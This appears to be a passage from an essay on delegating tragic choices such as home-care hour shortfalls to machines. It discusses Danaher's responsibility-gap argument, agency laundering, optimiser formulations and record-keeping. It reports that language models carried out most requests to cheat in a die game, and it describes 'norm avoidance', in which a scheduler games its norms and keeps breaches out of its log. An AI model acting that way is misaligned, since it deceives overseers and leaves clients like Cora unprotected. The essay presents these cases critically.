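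Danaher's proposal goes further than a guideline, but some American states planned something closer to it, with people making the choices. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* reports that 15 of 26 state guidelines recommended separate triage committees, partly to reduce distress among clinicians at the bedside. This moves some of the burden to the committee. In *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations*, team members in Washington State found the task morally weighty and tried to keep their compassion for individual patients. *Ethical dilemmas due to the Covid-19 pandemic* warns that bedside staff can still suffer further when a patient does badly, or when others blame them for a decision to stop treatment that they did not share.

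A machine could spare the committee members, but a nurse would still have to disconnect the ventilator. In home care, a carer would still have to leave Cora at noon.

The law professor Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed Danaher's article for the website Jotwell in 2022, suggests that delegating content moderation might be worthwhile. If software could do the job as well as people, nobody would have to look at the worst posts. Crootof still expects to keep arguing for closing accountability gaps, and her example is compatible with that. Moderators would be spared because they no longer see the posts, and the company could still answer for each post its software removes. Much of the relief Danaher wants may therefore not require a responsibility gap.

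### Coins and arbitrators

A simpler way to avoid the burden is to draw lots. The legal scholars Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky defend lotteries for disputes where the claims are equally strong and time and resources are short. If three sailors are on a raft that can hold only two, drawing lots spares them from ranking one another's lives. Danaher replies that machines can help run large lotteries, and that many tragic choices, such as dividing a budget among hospitals, require weighing claims.

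He is right about most of Cora's schedule, because no one could have used a coin to work out how to leave only one client short. But a coin toss would have settled the tie between Ada and Cora just as well as the scheduler did. A coordinator who tosses a coin doesn't have to decide that Ada matters more, and she can still tell Cora who tossed it and why.

According to Danaher, Ezio Di Nucci objects that nobody can delegate responsibility to a machine. If a hospital's managers divided their budget themselves and the result was bad, they would be responsible. Di Nucci sees no reason why choosing to let a machine divide it should change that.

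Danaher answers that deciding to delegate differs from making the tragic choice. The farmers may be right to go to an arbitrator, whatever the arbitrator decides. This defends the agency against blame, since an agency that chose its scheduler carefully is not at fault for Monday's tie-break, but it is a weaker reason for nobody to answer Cora. The farmers can ask the arbitrator for reasons, but if the scheduler cannot answer for its decision, Cora can ask only the agency.

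He adds that people who understand how tragic a choice was should be slow to blame whoever delegated it. That seems right, but they should be equally slow to blame a planner who made the choice herself, so this point gives no reason to prefer a machine.

Danaher's boldest reply is that nobody should be responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, so delegating the choice loses nothing of value. He hopes machines will help people stop expecting someone to be responsible. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim, following Williams, that the obligation to Cora lingers after the decision. If it lingers, somebody still has it. His weaker premise avoids the conflict by relying only on how the choice seems to people. On that premise, a machine that feels nothing could eliminate the remainder, but only because "remainder" now means the planner's distress and no longer includes Cora's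 claim to ten hours.

People feel less responsible when a machine leaves them no choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses, and an AI system let participants choose from all six, four, two or only one. The drone always crashed in the last emergency, whatever participants did. Those with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than the other participants, and felt they had less knowledge and causal influence. Having two options rather than six made no significant difference.

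A coordinator who can still swap Ada and Cora would therefore probably keep feeling responsible, although a simulated crash hurts nobody and may be a poor guide to real shortfalls. The groups that felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible, since all the groups rated the developer about equally. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI system did not change either, but the results include a difference between the group with one option and the group with six.

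Observers may be harder to persuade than the people making the decision. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed selfish advice. On a scale where higher scores meant the adviser was more responsible, human advisers averaged 37.8 and AI advisers 35.7. This very small difference gives no sign that blaming an AI adviser works better than blaming a human one.

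### Laundering a decision

Some people will delegate to avoid questions. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare this with money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with legitimate income. They imagine the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject. The head gives the decision to a committee of people known to oppose it, then tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. On their definition, a person launders their agency when:

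1. they are morally responsible for some matter;
2. they give another person, process or machine a causal part in it;
3. they present that person, process or machine as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability;
4. this hides the extent of their own causal part;
5. as a result, they fail to account properly for what happens.

In a second version, the head expects the same result but sets up the committee out of a commitment to democratic government. This is not laundering, because the head has to account only for setting up the committee, and everyone can see that decision.

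Rubel and colleagues give the real example of the Houston school district, which used software called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. Nobody could practically check a teacher's score, because recalculating one meant recalculating them all. The district defended the software as a reliable measure of students' progress, which is not the same as what each teacher contributed.

A home-care agency could do something similar. Suppose it wants to save on travel, and Cora lives furthest from the office. It gives travel costs a heavy weight in the scheduler, then tells her that the software balanced everybody's needs.

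Danaher first answers that a truly tragic choice leaves nothing of value to launder, since nobody ought to be responsible for it. This does not meet the objection. The head of department launders the decision even if abolishing the subject was right, because colleagues cannot get the real reasons. Rubel and colleagues add that talk of a responsibility gap can itself be a way of laundering. If a learning toy injures a child, its maker might say that machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have foreseen the accident, and so draw attention away from its decision to sell the toy without full testing.

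Danaher's better answer is that organisations should discuss openly, before they delegate, whether a choice is really tragic and whether the benefits justify the loss of human agency. An agency that did this would resemble the second head of department. Cora could also question the people who had defended the delegation in public, so the gap would be smaller than the one Danaher set out to defend.

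Experiments suggest that people are tempted to launder their choices through a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, report 13 of them. In two, with 597 and 801 participants, people saw ten rolls of a die and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. When participants reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. Honesty fell to about 75 per cent when they wrote explicit rules for a machine, about 50 per cent when they chose a set of examples to train it, and about 15 per cent when they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The last figure counts even one notch away from accuracy as partial cheating, but the main results held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead.

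The agency's travel weighting works much like the dial. A manager who would never write "give Cora less because she lives far away" might readily increase the weight given to cost.

Human and machine agents also responded differently to requests to cheat. When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked humans in the die game, and only slightly more often in a game about paying tax. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while four language models, all since superseded, carried out about 60 to 95 per cent. Strongly worded bans on the specific kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance. Köbis and colleagues suggest that humans refuse because they find cheating morally uncomfortable. If so, the discomfort that Danaher wants to spare people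 is also a safeguard, since a planner who dreads cutting Cora's hours may refuse when the reason for the cut is bad.

Unlike tragic choices, these games have an honest answer, so the results bear more on the danger of laundering than on good-faith delegation. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people behave better in a game about avoiding a shared loss. After both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74 per cent of participants in two of the studies by Köbis and colleagues said they would rather do it themselves in future, though a die roll is less of a burden than a triage decision.

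### Trade-offs in plain sight

Danaher's last objection is that machines may add to the burden by making trade-offs harder to ignore. It comes from the debate over COMPAS, software that some American courts use to predict who will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk more often than it did white defendants. Researchers then showed that a system usually cannot meet several reasonable standards of fairness all at once.

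An invented example shows why. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, a tool labels 60 per cent of the reoffenders high risk, and 60 per cent of the people it labels high risk reoffend. It labels 50 people in the first group, 30 correctly and 20 wrongly, and 20 people in the second, 12 correctly and 8 wrongly. The tool treats the groups alike by those two standards, but it wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend (40 per cent) and only 8 of the 80 in the second (10 per cent).

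A human judge may make the same compromise without noticing. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues therefore see an advantage in algorithms, which require somebody to choose the standard explicitly. Danaher accepts that designers can build systems this way, but replies that they can also build opaque ones, which are sometimes better because they relieve people of the choice.

This is Danaher's weakest reply. The planner takes comfort in an opaque scheduler because she doesn't know what it gave up, which is very close to illusionism, the strategy he finds least attractive morally. Opacity also makes it harder to meet his own condition that people be confident the system deals with the competing claims. Danaher admits that choosing among the coping strategies is itself a kind of tragic choice, which he calls a "meta-tragedy". So by his own reasoning, whoever decides to delegate is left with a remainder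 too.

### Someone who bears the weight

Susienka is mainly concerned with people who already have duties to the person they are deciding about, such as a doctor to a patient or a judge to a defendant. Her argument has four steps:

1. Doctors and judges owe these people recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as persons.
2. To show it, somebody must bear the moral weight of the decision. They must grasp what it means for this person's life and endorse it as their own.
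3. AI cannot do this, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.
4. So leaving such a decision to AI denies the person respect, even if human experts would have decided the same way.

Susienka thinks the people who delegate also lose something. A judge who must impose a harsh sentence on the person in front of her has reason to ask whether the law is too harsh. Someone who only reads out a computer's answer may stop asking. Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public debate should settle which ones. She concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option available, and that people who have suffered from biased human judges may prefer it.

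Semler would question step 3, but the move from step 2 to step 4 is doubtful even if step 3 is true. Step 2 calls for someone to endorse the decision, and a person can do that without having worked it out. Suppose a planner at one agency draws up the hours by hand in a hurry and sends Cora an automatic text. At another, a scheduler proposes the hours, and a coordinator reads Cora's file, looks for a better answer, finds none and rings her. Cora gets more recognition from the second agency.

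Susienka doubts that this kind of arrangement would work, because people who can overrule a machine rarely do and may end up being blamed for its decisions. The Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to deal with the problem in the Loomis case by holding that judges may consult COMPAS only if independent factors also support the sentence. Rubel and colleagues think this keeps responsibility with the judge, although they allow that a judge might unknowingly invent reasons to fit the score. Susienka observes that in practice courts have often treated COMPAS as a stand-alone tool.

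Endorsement therefore means little unless the person has the time, the information and the authority to refuse. Home care agencies can provide all three. The 300 tragic choices a year are spread over roughly 190 agencies, or one or two each, so spending an hour on every choice would take an agency only one or two hours a year. That is also a much lighter burden than the one Danaher has in mind.

Susienka also objects that AI judges people by statistics, when a person deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". Taken strictly, this would rule out a doctor's prognosis, which rests on what happened to other patients. Cora can more reasonably ask somebody to check whether what is true of people like her is also true of her, such as whether her brother still lives at her address.

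People who make these decisions do not always provide recognition either. *Moral Distress Trajectories of Physicians 1 Year after the COVID-19 Outbreak* quotes a doctor who felt like a judge playing God and "became like a robot to survive". Another recalled the team assessing nearly 250 patients a day. Susienka could say that a doctor who fails to show respect under such pressure is at least capable of showing it. But a right to a human decision would have done little for those patients. Software that did some of the sorting might have given the doctors time to speak to them.

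Tuvida, in *Beyond Moral Regret Asymmetric Altruism and the Problem of Tragic Dilemmas* (2026), finds each of Danaher's three strategies inadequate on its own. Tuvida argues that illusionism is self-deception, that delegation pushes regret down to more junior staff, and that taking total responsibility wears doctors out because they blame themselves for things they could not control. The criticism of delegation fits human hierarchies better than machines, since a machine has no regret to bear. Tuvida also argues that a doctor who delegates the choice remains responsible for the patient, and this applies whether the choice goes to a junior colleague or a machine.

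Tuvida's alternative draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom responsibility to another person comes before any reasoning and never runs out. A doctor who has given the last intensive care bed to one patient can still go beyond duty for the patient who did not get it, by staying with him, easing his pain and making sure he does not die alone. Tuvida concedes that many health workers already did such things without drawing on Levinas. The advice is useful here because a doctor can follow it whether she, a committee or a machine allocated the bed. It also addresses inadequate emotional support for patients and families, which staff in the Dutch survey ranked as the leading cause of their distress.

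### Which parts can go

Danaher's case for leaving the remainder with no one is strongest when the remainder is a feeling. If agent-regret belongs to whoever made the choice, and no person made it, then no one is failing to feel something they should. Cora also gains nothing if a planner loses sleep over the choice but never calls her.

Acknowledgement is different because it is for Cora's benefit, even if the call is painful for the person who makes it. Danaher's argument gives the agency a good reason to make the call easier, for instance by sharing such calls among managers. It does not justify skipping the call, because a manager's relief does not make up for Cora's loss.

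Cora is also missing the same hours whether or not anyone feels bad about them. Danaher suggests social insurance funds for victims of serious harm that nobody anticipated. Cora's shortfall was anticipated, so the agency has even less excuse for having no plan to repair it.

Prevention is most at risk when no one feels distress over these choices. Bow and colleagues point out that the events that cause moral distress may be injustices that need correcting for their own sake. A planner who hates telling clients they will get fewer hours than they need has a reason to keep pressing the council for more. If the agency replaces her with an AI scheduler, someone else has to press the council, perhaps a manager who meets with it every month to review each client who fell below their threshold.

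## How a remainder can be detected and recorded

A manager can review the clients who fell below their thresholds only if she knows who they are, and the output of scheduling software may not identify them. An optimiser, a program that searches for the best option by some measure, returns a schedule and a status message. The message would correctly be "optimal" in Cora's short week, because no other schedule does better, but it would also be "optimal" in a week when all three clients got their full hours. Regret, as machine learning measures it, would be zero in both weeks. Whether the software gives any sign of Cora's unmet claim depends on how the developer formulated the problem.

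### Two ways to write the same shortage

A developer could write it as a linear programme, which minimises a sum subject to limits that are also sums. Let a, b and c be the weekly hours for Ada, Ben and Cora, and let u, v and w be their shortfalls, none of them negative. The task is to minimise u + v + w, subject to four limits:

- a + u ≥ 25
- b + v ≥ 20
- c + w ≥ 25
- a + b + c ≤ 60

The first three limits add up to a + b + c + u + v + w ≥ 70. The hours come to at most 60, so the shortfalls come to at least 10. This short proof shows that no planner could have done better, and Cora could check it herself.

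The schedule of 25, 20 and 15, the equal split (with shortfalls of 5, 0 and 5) and the proportional cut all reach the minimum total shortfall of 10 hours, so the programme treats them as equally good. Software that uses the simplex method, a standard technique, stops at a corner of the set of possible answers, and every best corner here takes all 10 hours from one client. Which client loses them may depend on the order in which the agency typed in the names.

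The solution also gives shadow prices, which show how much the minimum would change if a limit moved by one unit. The 60-hour limit has a shadow price of 1, so each extra hour of care removes an hour of shortfall, and ten more hours would end the dilemma. But the thresholds also have a shadow price of 1. Lowering Cora's assessed need by an hour reduces the total as much as finding another hour of care, so the total doesn't show whether the agency hired a carer or rewrote her assessment.

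The scheduler's developer chose a different objective, to leave as few clients as possible below their thresholds. With 60 hours the answer is one, because any two clients need at most 50 hours and all three need 70. The two measures respond very differently to a change in the budget:

| Weekly hours | Smallest total shortfall | Fewest clients below threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 26 | 2 |
| 45 | 25 | 1 |
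| 60 | 10 | 1 |
| 69 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 |

The number of clients left short does not change when nine hours are added or 15 are cut. A schedule of 25, 20 and 0 hours scores the same as one of 25, 20 and 15, so this objective alone does not require the software to send Cora anyone. The developer can fix this by minimising the number of clients left short first and then, among the schedules that tie, the total shortfall. The agency should report both figures to the council, since either one alone could mislead it.

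A developer can also use a solver to answer Nussbaum's tragic question directly. If the developer requires all three thresholds and allows no shortfalls, the solver returns "infeasible" and no schedule. An agency needs a rota for Monday, so the developer has to allow shortfalls, and the solver then returns a rota without that warning. It takes little extra work to run the strict version first, save the result and then run the version that produces a rota. Some solvers can also list a smallest set of requirements that cannot all be met together. Here the set contains the three thresholds and the 60-hour limit, and relaxing any one of them far enough would remove the conflict.

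"Infeasible" means only that no division of the 60 hours works. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) distinguishes true dilemmas from resolvable conflicts, which can be settled, for instance, by a creative solution that satisfies everyone or compensation that fully offsets a loss. If Ada and Cora lived in the same building, one carer might cook for both, and 60 hours might be enough. According to the paper, treating a resolvable conflict as a dilemma wastes effort, while treating a dilemma as resolvable risks "moral blindness". Giving Cora priority in the next tie would not resolve her case, because it would not fully offset a week of missed care.

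### Agents that reason from duties

An agent that reasons from duties seems better able to notice when two of them conflict. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes a learning agent that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People wander onto the bridge and sometimes fall into the water. The agent has one rule to wait when someone is on the bridge and another to rescue anyone who is drowning. If one person is drowning and another blocks the way, it cannot do both. Unless it has learned to rank the rules, its logic produces two acceptable sets of duties, one that includes waiting and one that includes rescuing, and the agent picks one at random.

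The logic comes from the philosopher John Horty, and its verdict can be read in two ways. On the conflict account, the agent ought to wait and also ought to rescue. On the disjunctive account, it ought only to do one or the other. Baum and colleagues adopt the disjunctive account, so an agent that waits while someone drowns has done everything it ought to. Philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist say the same about a rescuer who can reach only one of two swimmers. Here a developer has settled that dispute in code, in a way that leaves no remainder.

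A trace of the lost duty remains only if a "moral judge" (a person or program that reviews the agent's actions) objects. The judge states what the agent should have done and why, and the agent ranks the judge's rule above the ones it followed. This changes future decisions but does not record who drowned. Once rescuing outranks waiting, the logic produces only one acceptable set of duties, so the next conflict of this kind no longer appears as a tie.

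In home care, a complaint from Cora would teach such an agent to favour her over Ada every week. If Ada then complained, the agent would have to rank each of them above the other. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may be inconsistent and leave the problem for later work.

A developer could easily add a better record by logging every triggered rule that the chosen action fails to satisfy, since the agent already works out which rules the situation triggers. This would work even after the agent has learned a ranking, because an outranked rule is still triggered.

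Dargasz (2025) built a first version of the agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Dargasz argues that if the agent learns to put rescue first, it can justifiably push someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person. The person it pushed is then in the water, so its rescue rule applies to them too. But the rule would apply in the same way if they had slipped, because nothing in it reflects that the agent put them there.

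*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) tested agents that may abandon an assigned task for moral reasons. One type, the "dutiful" agent, also preserves its commitment to the task. This is closer to Williams's view that a losing obligation persists. However, the commitment is to the user's task, and someone like Cora would need the agent to preserve its commitment to her.

### Duties that begin with a breach

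A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies when another duty is not met. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it is not full, ought to place an order next. The duty to order applies whether or not the agent was careless, which makes the idea useful for tragic choices. The agency ought to give Cora 25 hours, and if it does not, it ought to tell her why and make up the time.

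Standard deontic logic, the basic logic of obligation, cannot express this. It treats something as obligatory only if it is true in every ideal world. In an ideal world Cora gets her 25 hours and nobody writes to her about missing ones, so the letter cannot be obligatory. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains that the logic needs several levels of better and worse. It would be best for Cora to get 25 hours, worse for her to get 15 with an explanation, and worse still for her to get 15 and hear nothing. A logic that only separates ideal worlds from the rest cannot distinguish the last two.

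Learning agents have had a similar difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) reported that its method could miss conflicts between norms, and could also miss contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once an agent has broken a rule. It suggested larger penalties for agents that break more rules. Otherwise, an agent that has already broken one rule may lose nothing by ignoring what it ought to do next. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, penalized violations and showed in case studies that agents could then learn contrary-to-duty obligations.

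*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) extended the method to neural networks playing Pac-Man. In the hardest version, Pac-Man had to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points, was forbidden to eat ghosts, and had to give up a turn after eating one. The agent trained with the better of two learning algorithms ate about 1.10 ghosts per game and failed to give up the turn 0.0032 times per game, or roughly once in 340 ghosts. An agent that learned only to score points ate 3.64 ghosts per game and failed to give up the turn after 3.39 of them.

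So an agent can learn to carry out a follow-up duty very reliably. Counting violations of each norm separately also helps distinguish forced breaches from avoidable ones, since the rules forced Pac-Man to eat one ghost per game and eating any more was avoidable. But the lost turn doesn't help the ghost, so whoever writes the follow-up rule has to make sure it benefits the person who lost out.

Dong, van der Torre and Yu start from that person's side in *Contrary-to-Duty Rights*. In their example, a city fails to pay a contractor on time for renovating a park. Under one arrangement, the contractor automatically gains a claim to compensation, while under another the contractor must first formally recognise the breach. Their proposed system keeps a list of live claims and their origins, and leaves any choice between permitted responses to the parties.

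The automatic arrangement is much safer for Cora, because a client who is missing meals may not feel up to complaining and may not know that she was entitled to 25 hours. But the model has a weakness in tragic cases. If the parties treat the city's late payment as an exception, because of a budget freeze for example, there is no breach and no compensation, although they can agree on a new deadline. An agency could likewise call its shortage an exception, which would cancel Cora's claim in the weeks when she needs it. To prevent this, her agreement with the agency would have to state that a shortage is not an exception and that nobody can revise her 25 hours without her consent.

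### Whether language models notice who loses out

Many agencies will have no formal list of duties and may ask a language model for advice. Older tests reveal little about whether a model would identify an unmet claim. The Moral Machine Experiment collected nearly 40 million answers about whom a self-driving car should spare, and some researchers then used these answers to judge algorithms. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects that this measures only how closely an algorithm matches average opinion. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) adds that forced-choice tests can record only a binary answer. A model that picks the right option and points out what the loser is still owed gets the same mark as one that only picks the option.

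*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, grades models' moral reasoning. Experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, such as whether a model mentions a particular person's interests, for 1,000 scenarios. On the 500 scenarios used for testing, the reasoning of 14 models met 81.1 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 52.7 per cent of those about identifying relevant considerations and 47.9 per cent of those about weighing them logically. One model did not consider the patients when reasoning about whether to use AI in mental health care.

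By comparison, essays that experts wrote as examples of high-quality reasoning averaged only 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 means meeting every criterion. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the test underestimates the models. They gave models the experts' own task of listing what a good analysis should cover. Lists by three large models captured 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the experts' points, whereas the same models' ordinary answers scored 68 to 72 per cent. Zhu and Lazar also had AI models rewrite the 44 per cent of criteria that they judged too specific, which raised the average score from 70.9 to 89.3.

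The first result is more useful to an agency. A model may leave Cora's claim out of its advice even if it could identify the claim when asked, so the agency should ask separately for a list of everyone with a claim and what each person would lose. Even then, the lists missed between a tenth and a sixth of the experts' points. Zhu and Lazar caution that a model can do well on tidy written dilemmas and fail in messier settings where it has to work out for itself what matters. Both tests also concern the reasoning behind a choice, so a model could do well on them and still not mention, after recommending a schedule, that somebody should ring Cora.

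Models can also suggest alternatives to the options in a dilemma. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two options to each of 307 dilemmas, a compromise and one that changed the terms of the conflict. People chose one of the added options about 60 per cent of the time. Fifteen models chose them 41 per cent of the time when humans had written them and 82 per cent when GPT-5 had, though the two sets covered different dilemmas. Evaluators generally preferred alternatives written by three models to those written by humans, but the models' alternatives were better structured and somewhat less practical.

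Somebody who knows the clients should therefore check any such suggestion. Cora, for example, may not have the helpful neighbours that a rota would need. A compromise can also make things worse, as the proportional cut does.

### What to write down

A record of Cora's week could fit on one page:

| Entry | Cora's week |
|---|---|
| Claim unmet | She needs 25 hours and gets 15. The entry gives the date of her assessment and any later change to it, with the reason |
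| Person affected | Cora, with the visits she will miss and the risks that follow |
| Options rejected | Cutting Ada instead, which tied; an equal split, which leaves two clients short; a proportional cut, which leaves all three short |
| What would have avoided it | Ten more carer-hours; fewer would have reduced the shortfall without ending it |
| Who must respond | A named manager, with a date for ringing Cora and a date for restoring the hours |

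Recording the date of the assessment guards against an agency closing the gap by lowering the threshold. Cora can use the rejected options to challenge the choice, but her copy should not name Ada or describe Ada's health. The manager needs to have seen these options herself to explain them to Cora, although Danaher sees some value in software that hides such trade-offs.

The entry should name the manager, not just "the scheduling team," because a particular person has to call Cora. It should stay open until the manager has spoken to Cora and the agency has restored what it can. If the manager leaves before then, the agency should name someone else in the entry.

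The council also needs the record, to judge whether the rules should change. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that monitors behaviour, assesses each violation and matches it to an appropriate response. It logs some violations as a signal that the rules need reform. An agency could likewise send Cora's full entry to the manager and an anonymous version to the council.

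The agency should test all of this before relying on it. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* checks a contrary-to-duty obligation by forcing the agent into a breach and examining what it then ought to do. The agency can likewise give the scheduler an invented week with too few hours and check whether an entry reaches the manager.

### What a record can miss

A record can contain only the claims somebody has coded. In Kanwal and colleagues' framework, a model with limited resources merges people into groups and must then treat everyone in a group the same. If a scheduler lists Ada and Cora only as "25-hour clients", it cannot record that Cora is afraid of bathing alone. If Cora's niece takes unpaid leave to cover the missing visits, the record omits her lost wages, and Cora's week may even look less serious because nobody reports a missed meal. A blank box for losses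 the software did not list would help, provided the manager asks Cora what to put in it.

Software may also learn to keep breaches out of its record. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes "norm avoidance", in which an agent games its norms much as it would game a reward in reward hacking. Suppose thresholds do not apply while a client is awaiting reassessment, and the developer penalises the scheduler for each recorded shortfall. The scheduler might learn to request reassessments just before a difficult week. The log would show no breach, but Cora would still go without a bath. Comparing the log with the hours carers worked would expose this.

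People as well as software can make a record meaningless. If the system flags every visit that moves by ten minutes, the manager will soon approve entries without reading them. Flagging only clients below their thresholds would give her fewer entries and more time to read each one. An inspector could also ring the clients in some closed entries, and might learn that a box marked "client informed" meant only that Cora received an automatic text.

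Even a complete and honest entry is not the same as regret, and a manager can read it and feel nothing. But it shows her whom to ring, and when she does, she may hear how Cora spent the afternoon waiting for a carer who was not coming.
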